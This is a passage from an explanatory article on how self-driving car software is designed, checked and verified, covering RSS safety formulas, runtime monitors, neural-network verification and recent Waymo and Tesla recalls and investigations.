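Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also estimate how long it would take to remove rare failures by collecting data. Suppose a million cars each drive for an hour a day, and the software has 1,000 kinds of failure left, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. The fleet has about one failure a day. To make failures ten times rarer, engineers have to fix 900 kinds, and they discover each one only when it happens. The article puts this at around three years, but that assumes a new kind keeps appearing every day. As engineers fix failures,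 the remaining ones turn up less often, and the expected time is

1000 × (1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or a little over six years. Even this assumes that every repair works and causes no new failure. The same sum applies to rare failures in a modular system, though, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that nobody knows how such failures are really distributed.

They also dispute that a single network eliminates hand-written rules. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those recordings from its training data. The rule about stopping was then in the data-selection software, so someone inspecting only the car's software wouldn't find it.

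Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separately developed layers for perception, planning and control, with written safety rules. Planning is increasingly learned at Mobileye too. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports Shashua as saying that planning needs much more training data than perception, and Mobileye gets this data from simulation.

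Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, keeps readable outputs partly so that its engineers can write rules based on them. Its planner proposes many manoeuvres and ranks them with a reward inferred from expert drivers. Engineers add fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) points out that nobody can write the rule "don't depart the roadway" unless the software has a usable representation of a roadway.

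### Wayve and NVIDIA

Wayve, a London company, trains one large network for many kinds of car and sensor. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees with part of Mobileye's argument. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that developers can't just "pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away", and that they need an architecture that supports a safety case. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software, and Nissan's technology chief told Reuters it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions."

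NVIDIA runs two complete systems in parallel. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network does the main driving while a classical system provides safety limits, according to NVIDIA. The NVIDIA DRIVE AV product page describes the second system as "safety-certified" but doesn't explain what happens when the two disagree.

| Company | Inputs | Readable intermediate outputs | Learned parts | Classical parts | Automation |
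|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cameras, lidar, radar, detailed map | Objects and road layout, used in driving | Encoder, vision-language model, decoder | Physical limits and traffic laws in a separate check | Level 4 |
| Tesla | Cameras, map, navigation, audio | Objects, lights and road edges, as side outputs | One network | Not disclosed | Level 2 for owners; driverless taxis in three cities as of June 2026 |
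| Mobileye | Cameras, radar, lidar, shared map | Road users, lanes, obstacles | Models for each layer | Calculations in planning; safety rules | Driver assistance to driverless |
| Aurora | Several sensor types | Traffic-light state, likely actions of others | Perception, prediction, ranking of manoeuvres | Fixed traffic rules | Driverless trucks |
| Wayve | Depends on the car | "Safety map" | One large network | Not disclosed | Robotaxi trials planned from 2026; driver assistance from 2027 |
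| NVIDIA | Several sensor types | Not described in detail | End-to-end system | Parallel safety system | Level 2 in the CLA; Level 4 planned |

### Are the designs converging?

In *Compound AI* (2026), Pratik Agarwal, who directs work on onboard driving software at General Motors, describes a planner that receives both embeddings and readable objects, much like Waymo's. Understanding AI argued in December 2025 that Waymo's system without the sensor fusion encoder would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's.

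Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the term "end-to-end". Elluswamy defined Tesla's approach as one in which "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Gradients are the directions in which training adjusts the weights. Waymo's system also meets Elluswamy's definition, since training uses the error in its driving output to adjust all three networks. Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, has said that "you can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

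But end-to-end training can make a readable output lose its meaning. Suppose one part multiplies an image measurement of 2 by a weight of 10 and reports a gap of 20 metres. The next part multiplies the gap by 0.5 and sets a speed of 10 metres per second. If training changes the weights to 20 and 0.25, the speed is still 10, but the reported gap is now 40 metres. A loss that measures only driving can't distinguish the two versions. To keep the number readable, developers need a second term:

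total loss = driving loss + λ × error in the reported gap

Here λ sets the weight of the readable output in the training loss. A system can therefore be trained end-to-end and still produce an output measured in metres, provided its developers include a term for that output in the loss. Tesla's auxiliary outputs and Waymo's objects both need something like this, though neither company has published its training losses.

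The designs still differ in how the readable output affects driving. If an engineer deleted a pedestrian from the object list in a strictly modular system, the planner would act as though she weren't there. Deleting her from Tesla's auxiliary output would leave the steering and acceleration unchanged, because they don't depend on it. In Waymo's system, the effect would depend on how much information about her the embeddings also carried. An assessor who finds a correct object list therefore learns something about the planner's input in a modular system, but in Tesla's case learns only that the network can locate the pedestrian.

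The companies have clearly moved towards transformers and end-to-end training, but they still differ on sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo considers lidar and radar necessary too. It is unclear how much hand-written code remains. Understanding AI rejects the idea that Waymo depends on hand-written rules, whereas Shirouzu reports that Waymo still uses a rules-based approach alongside end-to-end AI. Both Tesla and Waymo have commercial reasons to present their designs as distinctive.

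### What separate tests can establish

When driving software is divided into modules, engineers can check each module's output to look for the cause of a failure. If a truck doesn't move off at a green light, for example, Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, would ask whether the software missed the light, misread its colour, expected another car to run a red light or simply chose badly. If a network has no such outputs, Bagnell says, engineers can only find more examples, retrain it and hope that this fixes the problem.

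Testing modules separately also takes fewer tests. Suppose a traffic light can look 50 different ways and the surrounding traffic can take 200 arrangements. Testing the light detector and the planner separately takes 250 cases, while testing every combination takes 10,000. This saving depends on the surrounding traffic not affecting the light detector, but a lorry can hide the light, or its brake lamps can look like one.

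Separate outputs usually show where an error occurred but not what caused it, as with the misread speed limit sign. Bagnell compares this to a driver who can report "I thought the light was red" but has no real insight into why.

Modules that each pass their tests can also cause a crash together. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, compares them to fast relay runners who fumble the baton. Suppose a car plans to pass a cyclist with 0.9 metres to spare. The perception module places her 0.4 metres too far away, within its tolerance of 0.5. The prediction module underestimates her drift towards the car by 0.4 metres, also within its tolerance of 0.5. The steering then strays 0.2 metres towards her, within its tolerance of 0.25. The errors add up to 1.0 metre, so the car hits her.

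A module's output can be correct and still omit an important fact. Suppose the object list correctly shows a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The predictor gives a 90% chance that she will stay there, which is accurate because nine in ten pedestrians with the same record do stay. The planner correctly finds that keeping its speed scores best under its weights. But this pedestrian is looking at her phone, which the list doesn't record, and is about to step out. Each module would pass its own test, and only a test of the whole system in that scene would reveal the failure.

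## Safety checks on what the learned planner proposes

A separate component can test a learned planner's trajectory before the car follows it, even though nobody can tell from the planner's weights why it chose that trajectory. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a system with a doer (the planner), a checker and a fallback. The checker either allows the planner's trajectory or intervenes, in which case the fallback takes over, for example by braking.

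At the van, the planner might propose staying at 25 mph. The checker would calculate that the car will reach the pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, in 1.8 seconds, and would reject the trajectory. The fallback would then brake.

### Arguing about the check instead of the planner

With a safety check in place, an assessor doesn't have to analyze every trajectory an opaque planner might produce. The assessor can instead argue that no trajectory reaches the steering and brakes untested, that the check rejects the dangerous ones, and that the fallback is safe when it takes over. This argument doesn't depend on the planner's weights, so it still holds after engineers retrain the planner. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) makes the same case for using such a check even if developers haven't fully validated the learned parts.

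The hybrid planner Mosaic applies PDM-Closed's two-second collision check to both its candidates. Le Large and colleagues can trace every rejection to a particular component and reason. In the two original planners, the check worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at 4.05 metres per second squared.

One weakness of this check is that a two-second warning of a stationary obstacle can come too late. At that rate of braking, a car travelling faster than about 16 metres per second (36 mph) needs more road to stop than it would cover in two seconds without braking. One solution is to look for an escape route before accepting a trajectory. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method by Pek and Althoff that verifies that the car always has a valid path to a safe state.

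### The following distance in RSS

The best-known readable check comes from Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns common-sense rules into formulas. One rule is to take care where visibility is limited, which would apply at the van. Another is not to hit the car in front, and its formula gives the minimum following distance:

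d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max)

Here d is the gap in metres, v is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car brakes, and a is its maximum acceleration during that delay. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared:

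vρ = 20 × 0.5 = 10 m

½aρ² = 0.5 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.4 m

(v + ρa)²/2b_min = 21.5²/8 = 57.8 m

v_f²/2b_max = 20²/16 = 25 m

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

If the gap falls below 43 metres, the rear car has half a second to start braking at 4 metres per second squared or harder, and it must keep doing so until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof works because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and at that moment the formula still leaves enough room for the required response. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that can guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

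The theorem holds only if the assumed braking values are right, and the distance depends heavily on them:

| Rear car brakes at least at (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most at (m/s²) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 24 m |
| 4 | 8 | 43 m |
| 4 | 10 | 48 m |
| 4 | No limit | 68 m |
| 2 | 8 | 101 m |

The last row could describe a rear car on ice behind one that has just reached dry road. Koopman and colleagues point out that neither value is really known, because the front car may have better brakes or tyres than its manufacturer fitted, and the rear car's brakes may be hot or wet. Slopes and bends also change how hard a car can brake. If a developer assumed the worst everywhere, the car would always leave 101 metres, which few people would want. Koopman and colleagues suggest a separate set of values for each kind of condition, so that the main uncertainty is whether the car has chosen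 the right set. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help settle the values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula didn't cover. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4, with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres on the front car during the response time and another 1.5 metres before their speeds match. If they start less than 2.4 metres apart, they collide while both are still moving. The original proof had assumed that the front car brakes harder. Because the formula was readable, outsiders could find this omission and add a term to correct it.

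### Waymo's validation layer

In December 2025, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories its learned model produces. In August 2026, Waymo called the layer an AI-based safety system. The layer tests every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

It is unclear how much of the layer an assessor could read. A physical limit can be written as a line of code. For example, if the tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, the car can't take a bend with a radius of 20 metres faster than √(8 × 20) ≈ 12.6 metres per second. Traffic laws are harder to check. "Stop at a red light" is easy to write, but applying it requires knowing which light controls which lane, and that information usually comes from a network.

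Waymo says the layer uses techniques like reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", so at least part of it is probably learned. If a network decides whether a trajectory breaks a law, the assessor has a second opaque component to evaluate. It may still be easier to test than the planner, because its task is narrower and testers can compare its outputs with labelled examples. But such testing would give an error rate, whereas RSS offers a proof under stated assumptions.

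The layer may also share information with the planner. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the world decoder, which generates the trajectories, also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, one error in the decoder could both cause a bad trajectory and help it pass validation. Waymo calls the layer independent but hasn't specified which inputs and networks it shares with the planner.

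### How a check can fail

A check can only test a trajectory against the objects it receives. If the detector misses the pedestrian at the van and the check uses the detector's object list, the check will approve a path straight through her. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made a similar point about sensors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much."

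A check can be much less useful if it shares the planner's errors. Suppose the planner proposes a collision once in 10,000 trips, and the check misses one in 1,000 of these proposals. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, a collision gets through once in 10 million trips. But if a tenth of the planner's bad proposals come from objects missing from the list that both use, the check passes all of those, and a collision gets through about once in 100,000 trips. It would help to give the check its own data, such as lidar clusters that don't depend on the detector. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this problem separately from the RSS rules, in an argument about sensing that calls for at least two independent subsystems that can detect each object.

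A collision test will also pass a path that is clear of obstacles but forbidden. A lane closed for roadworks may be empty, and driverless cars have entered closed lanes. To reject such a path, the check needs a rule about closed lanes and a component that can recognise these lanes.

Making the check stricter causes needless braking. If it tests ten trajectories a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would cause three or four unnecessary interventions every hour. Salako and Muhammad treat the check as a classifier with two kinds of error, needless interventions and missed dangers. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions without showing whether they were needless stops or missed collisions. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such a log can make the software look safer than it is.

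It can also be hard to tell whether a safety check needed to intervene. If the check makes the car brake for a pedestrian and there is no collision, the pedestrian might have stopped anyway. Engineers have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and the result depends on how they assume the pedestrian would have behaved.

A check that often blocks dangerous proposals can hide the planner's faults, as backup braking did in one test with a cyclist. Suppose a planner makes one dangerous proposal per 1,000 trips and the check stops 99% of them, so one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash. If retraining makes dangerous proposals five times as frequent, the crash rate rises to one in 20,000 trips, which the operator of a small fleet might not notice for months. Rejections rise from about one to about five per 1,000 trips, which the operator would notice much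 sooner. An assessor should therefore ask for the rejection rate and for simulation results with the check switched off.

The fallback needs its own evidence. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system that checks its recovery manoeuvres, the car brakes if no trajectory passes. This braking doesn't have to pass the check and doesn't carry the same assurance. Braking is usually sensible on a city street, but a sudden stop on a freeway may put the car in the path of a lorry. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes high-speed emergency stops as a significant validation challenge.

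### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Other checks, called runtime monitors, look for signs that a network is in a situation it can't handle. A common kind, the out-of-distribution detector, compares new data with the training data and warns when they differ too much. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that these detectors must detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and slow drift.

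But an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, and a detector can miss someone in an ordinary one. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether three of these monitors could predict when an object detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the three monitors scored between 52.5 and 54.3. The researchers' own two-network monitor scored 92.9, but it had the advantage of training on examples of the detector's failures, which the other three did not.

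With this monitor's false alarm rate set to 5%, discarding the images it flagged raised the share of people detected from 64.3% to 84.5%. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in the bad-weather images that weren't flagged. A car couldn't simply discard flagged images while driving, so it would also have to decide how to respond to each one.

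Monitors can also compare forecasts with what road users did next. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes one that looks for a change in the pattern of errors. A monitor tuned to raise fewer false alarms generally takes longer to raise a real one. Such a monitor could warn that a car's predictor is doing badly in a new district, but it would probably be too slow to help the pedestrian at the van, where the car has one second to start braking. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a planner's trajectory matches the planner's own written description of the manoeuvre.

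### Proving properties of the network itself

Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tested. The usual method, bound propagation, uses the network's weights to calculate, from a range of inputs, a range that must contain the output. For example, the single unit that computed max(0, 20 − gap) has an output between 5 and 8 for any gap between 12 and 15 metres, so the car brakes throughout that range.

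In larger networks, the calculated ranges can become too wide to be useful. For example, if two units both output the same number between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to −0.5 to 0.5. Verification tools track some of the relationships between units' outputs and may split the problem many times, which takes a lot of computation in a large network.

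In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images and have between 5,152 and 101,888 units. At each of 133 positions along a road, they took a clear image and a matching one in fog, at night or in low sun, and calculated how far the steering could drift for any blend of the two. Testing ten blend strengths at every position would give 10¹³³ combinations, but the calculation took minutes on one graphics processor.

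Without any further driving, the method found conditions in which a network trained only in clear weather failed. It also gave preliminary evidence of failures at intermediate strengths, which tests of only the two extremes would miss. However, a blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like light fog, and the method couldn't handle the simulator's rain, which has a random element. The networks controlled only the steering, and the car's speed was fixed at 20 mph.

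An annual competition shows what the best tools can do with other networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports these results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that broke the property.

| Network | Size | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |
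| VGG16, for general photographs | 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunken YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Tiny vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 weights | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network in the table, though some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It proved none for the much smaller traffic sign networks, and usually found a slightly altered image that changed the network's answer. It proved 34 of the 50 properties of a network for adaptive cruise control and refuted the other 16.

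The tools can also be wrong. Another entrant reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but the organisers marked ten of its answers on other networks as incorrect or unsupported. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require tools to output proofs.

These networks are still far simpler than a driving system. An input image for VGG16 contains 150,528 numbers, while a single two-megapixel colour image contains six million. A car also has several cameras, and its driving system needs a memory. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that formal verification of such driving systems is much less developed than ordinary benchmark testing.

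Stating what to prove is another difficulty, and faster tools wouldn't remove it. An engineer can define "every image within a small distance of this one", but not "every image that contains a pedestrian". The car needs a learned detector because no one can write that second definition. The property to prove is easier to state when a network receives readable quantities such as speed and distance. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a mathematical model of straight-line highway driving to prove conditions for safe control decisions in that model. Engineers can then check a neural controller against those conditions while it drives, or try to prove in advance that it always meets them.

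## What recent failures revealed about causes and fixes

Proofs and monitors deal with failures that engineers have thought of in advance. Since 2025, self-driving cars have also failed on public roads in ways that their developers' tests did not catch. For some of these failures, public documents show how far anyone got in explaining them. An assessor would ask of each case what the records showed, what cause the company or the investigators named, and whether the fix kept the failure from happening again.

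### A car that moved out of a school bus's way

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a swing-out stop sign) extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it likely that other cars had done the same.

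A recording of the car going round the bus doesn't show why it did so. Waymo gave a reason in December, when it recalled the software of 3,067 cars. According to its unusually specific account, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features that stop the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

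Suppose a car is programmed to move whenever its predictor gives a probability above 0.5 that the car is blocking a bus. The old predictor gives 0.3 for a bus that is loading children, so the car waits. The new predictor is better on average but gives 0.6 for this bus, so the car drives off. The rule hasn't changed and works as written. The new predictor may pass its own tests too, so only a test of both together would reveal the fault. Waymo hasn't said whether its real features are written rules or learned, or what quantities they use.

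The timing supports Waymo's account. Its engineers found the behaviour in October, shortly after the release, while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. But Waymo didn't explain why the new method produced a different result for a bus that was loading children. The recall form has a separate field for the cause, which is blank in the published version.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo for more detail in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency requested video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users, with a brief explanation of each decision. If the video didn't make the car's behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced it. A recording in which the software predicts that the bus is about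 to pull away would be good evidence for Waymo's account, though it wouldn't show what in the scene led to that prediction. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which an assessor needs to know to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

### The incidents after the update

On 30 October 2025, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. In the example above, the car would now wait whether the predictor gave 0.3 or 0.6. Waymo linked 12 traffic tickets from between 25 September and 14 November to the original behaviour, and said that the behaviour had caused no collisions.

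The repair can only work if the software recognises that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are on. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, but the cause looks different. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, including one that followed the Waymo.

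Investigators could trace this failure easily because both the question and the answer were in words. The November update probably couldn't have prevented it, since the agent had just told the software that there were no active signals to wait for. It is harder to tell why the software needed to ask, since the car had stopped in clear daylight, facing a bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. Waymo could change how much the software relies on a remote agent's answer without retraining any network, for instance by requiring a second agent to confirm a "No".

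The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating a similar incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman writes that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 cars. It said it did so because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times'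 *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the original fault is gone. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before every car had the correction, while almost a year passed between the correction and NHTSA's review. Suppose there were two incidents a week before the update and one every two weeks after it. That would make 18 incidents in nine weeks and then 20 in 40 school weeks, so most would fall after the update even though the rate had dropped by three-quarters. The actual total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small news site that reviewed the agency's filing.

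Still, the behaviour clearly continued after the update. If the update had removed every cause, hardly any incidents would have followed, and the January case suggests that at least some of the later incidents had separate causes.

Waymo's reply concerns citations, and a car gets one only if someone records the violation and an authority acts on it. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car started moving while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny couldn't explain the difference. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March. An assessor would want to know how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered since then, because showing that a rare fault is gone requires a great many encounters without a violation.

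### Closed freeway lanes and a cause with "and/or" in it

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described one such trip in May, saying the car sped up even though there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

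Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it gave two possible reasons why cars had entered construction zones: the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. This wording is from a revision dated 2 July, but it also appears in the version NHTSA published with a date of 17 June, so the published explanation did not become more specific in those two weeks.

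The first possibility is a fault in planning and the second is a fault in perception, and it can be hard to tell from the car's behaviour which one occurred. Suppose a planner multiplies the penalty for driving in a closed lane by the probability that the lane is closed, then compares the result with a penalty of 6 for staying in its own lane behind some debris.

| Cost of using a closed lane | Probability that the lane is closed | Expected cost | Does the car enter? |
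|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 | No |
| 15 | 0.3 | 4.5 | Yes |

In the second row, an engineer could blame the low cost or the low probability, because correcting either one would keep the car out. "And/or" may therefore accurately describe what Waymo found. Correcting only the cost is risky, as the last row shows, because the perception network may give the next construction zone an even lower probability, and the car would enter again. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs probabilities and costs, and its recall report doesn't mention the validation layer.

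The remedy addressed both possible causes. From 16 June, Waymo installed software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June. Making these changes together was sensible for safety, but it made the cause harder to establish, because outsiders couldn't have told which change had worked if the entries had stopped.

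The remedy clearly didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The remedy may still have had some effect, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its fleet had since grown. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period.

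Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes the two events that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

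On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's earlier corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action. The DMV could impose the ban without knowing whether perception or planning was at fault. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

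On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall over cars entering closed lanes. It covers 4,488 cars and includes the company's sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo said that the entries had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy. The cars will stay off freeways until the remedy is ready. Outsiders can check this restriction without an explanation of the fault, and much more easily than they will be able to check the software remedy, because a single driverless Waymo on a freeway would show that the company had broken it.

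### An officer hidden by traffic

The other recall Waymo filed that day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* retells the company's account of a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

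The public knew much less at the time. A copy of a federal filing, *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), appears to describe the same collision, in Austin that month. Waymo wrote that its car had stopped where police were directing traffic, then proceeded once cross traffic had cleared. It slowed for a car that an officer had waved through, and the two collided. The Waymo was going 8 mph and nobody reported an injury, though both vehicles needed towing. The report did not mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, or that the officer had gone out of view. Someone who read only this report might suspect that the software couldn't understand hand signals, but the car had obeyed one.

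The officer being hidden explains when the car moved off, but not what happened to the instruction to stop. If the software stores the instruction as a labelled entry, such as "officer: stop", the fault may be a line of code that deletes the entry after a few seconds. If the instruction exists only in a network's embedding, it may fade as new images arrive, as the indicator light did in the simple recurrent network. Engineers would then have to retrain the network on scenes with hidden officers and test whether it retains information about them. The published accounts don't say which of these happened.

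Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too early to tell whether the update worked.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system in its customers' cars, so the driver is supposed to catch its errors. The cars have a monitor that should detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In 2024, NHTSA began investigating how the system performs in sun glare, fog and dust, after a Tesla using it killed a pedestrian. In nine crashes, including that one, the monitor didn't detect the problem until it was too late, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The agency has since raised the investigation to its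 highest level, an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

Tesla updated the monitor after the pedestrian's death, but the new version would have affected only three of the nine crashes. It might not have prevented even those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to respond. The update is no evidence that Tesla has dealt with the causes of the other six.

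NHTSA reviewed Tesla's replies and found additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", which shows roughly where the fault lies. Glare may have wiped the vehicle out of the image completely. Retraining couldn't fix that, and the car would need to slow down or use another sensor. Alternatively, the vehicle may have been faintly visible and the network missed it, in which case training on more such images might help. Engineers could begin to separate these explanations by asking people whether they can see a vehicle in the recorded images, although a person may also miss something that the image contains.

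Jalopnik favours adding radar, which Tesla stopped using in 2021. Elon Musk argued at the time that cameras had become so good that radar made the overall signal worse. The nine crashes alone don't settle this dispute, because they don't show how often radar would have caused needless braking.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting, which would leave investigators unable to look for the causes of the missing crashes.

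### Who was driving in Katy

In July 2026, the NTSB confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, that year had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*). Investigators could answer this important question quickly because it was about the driver.

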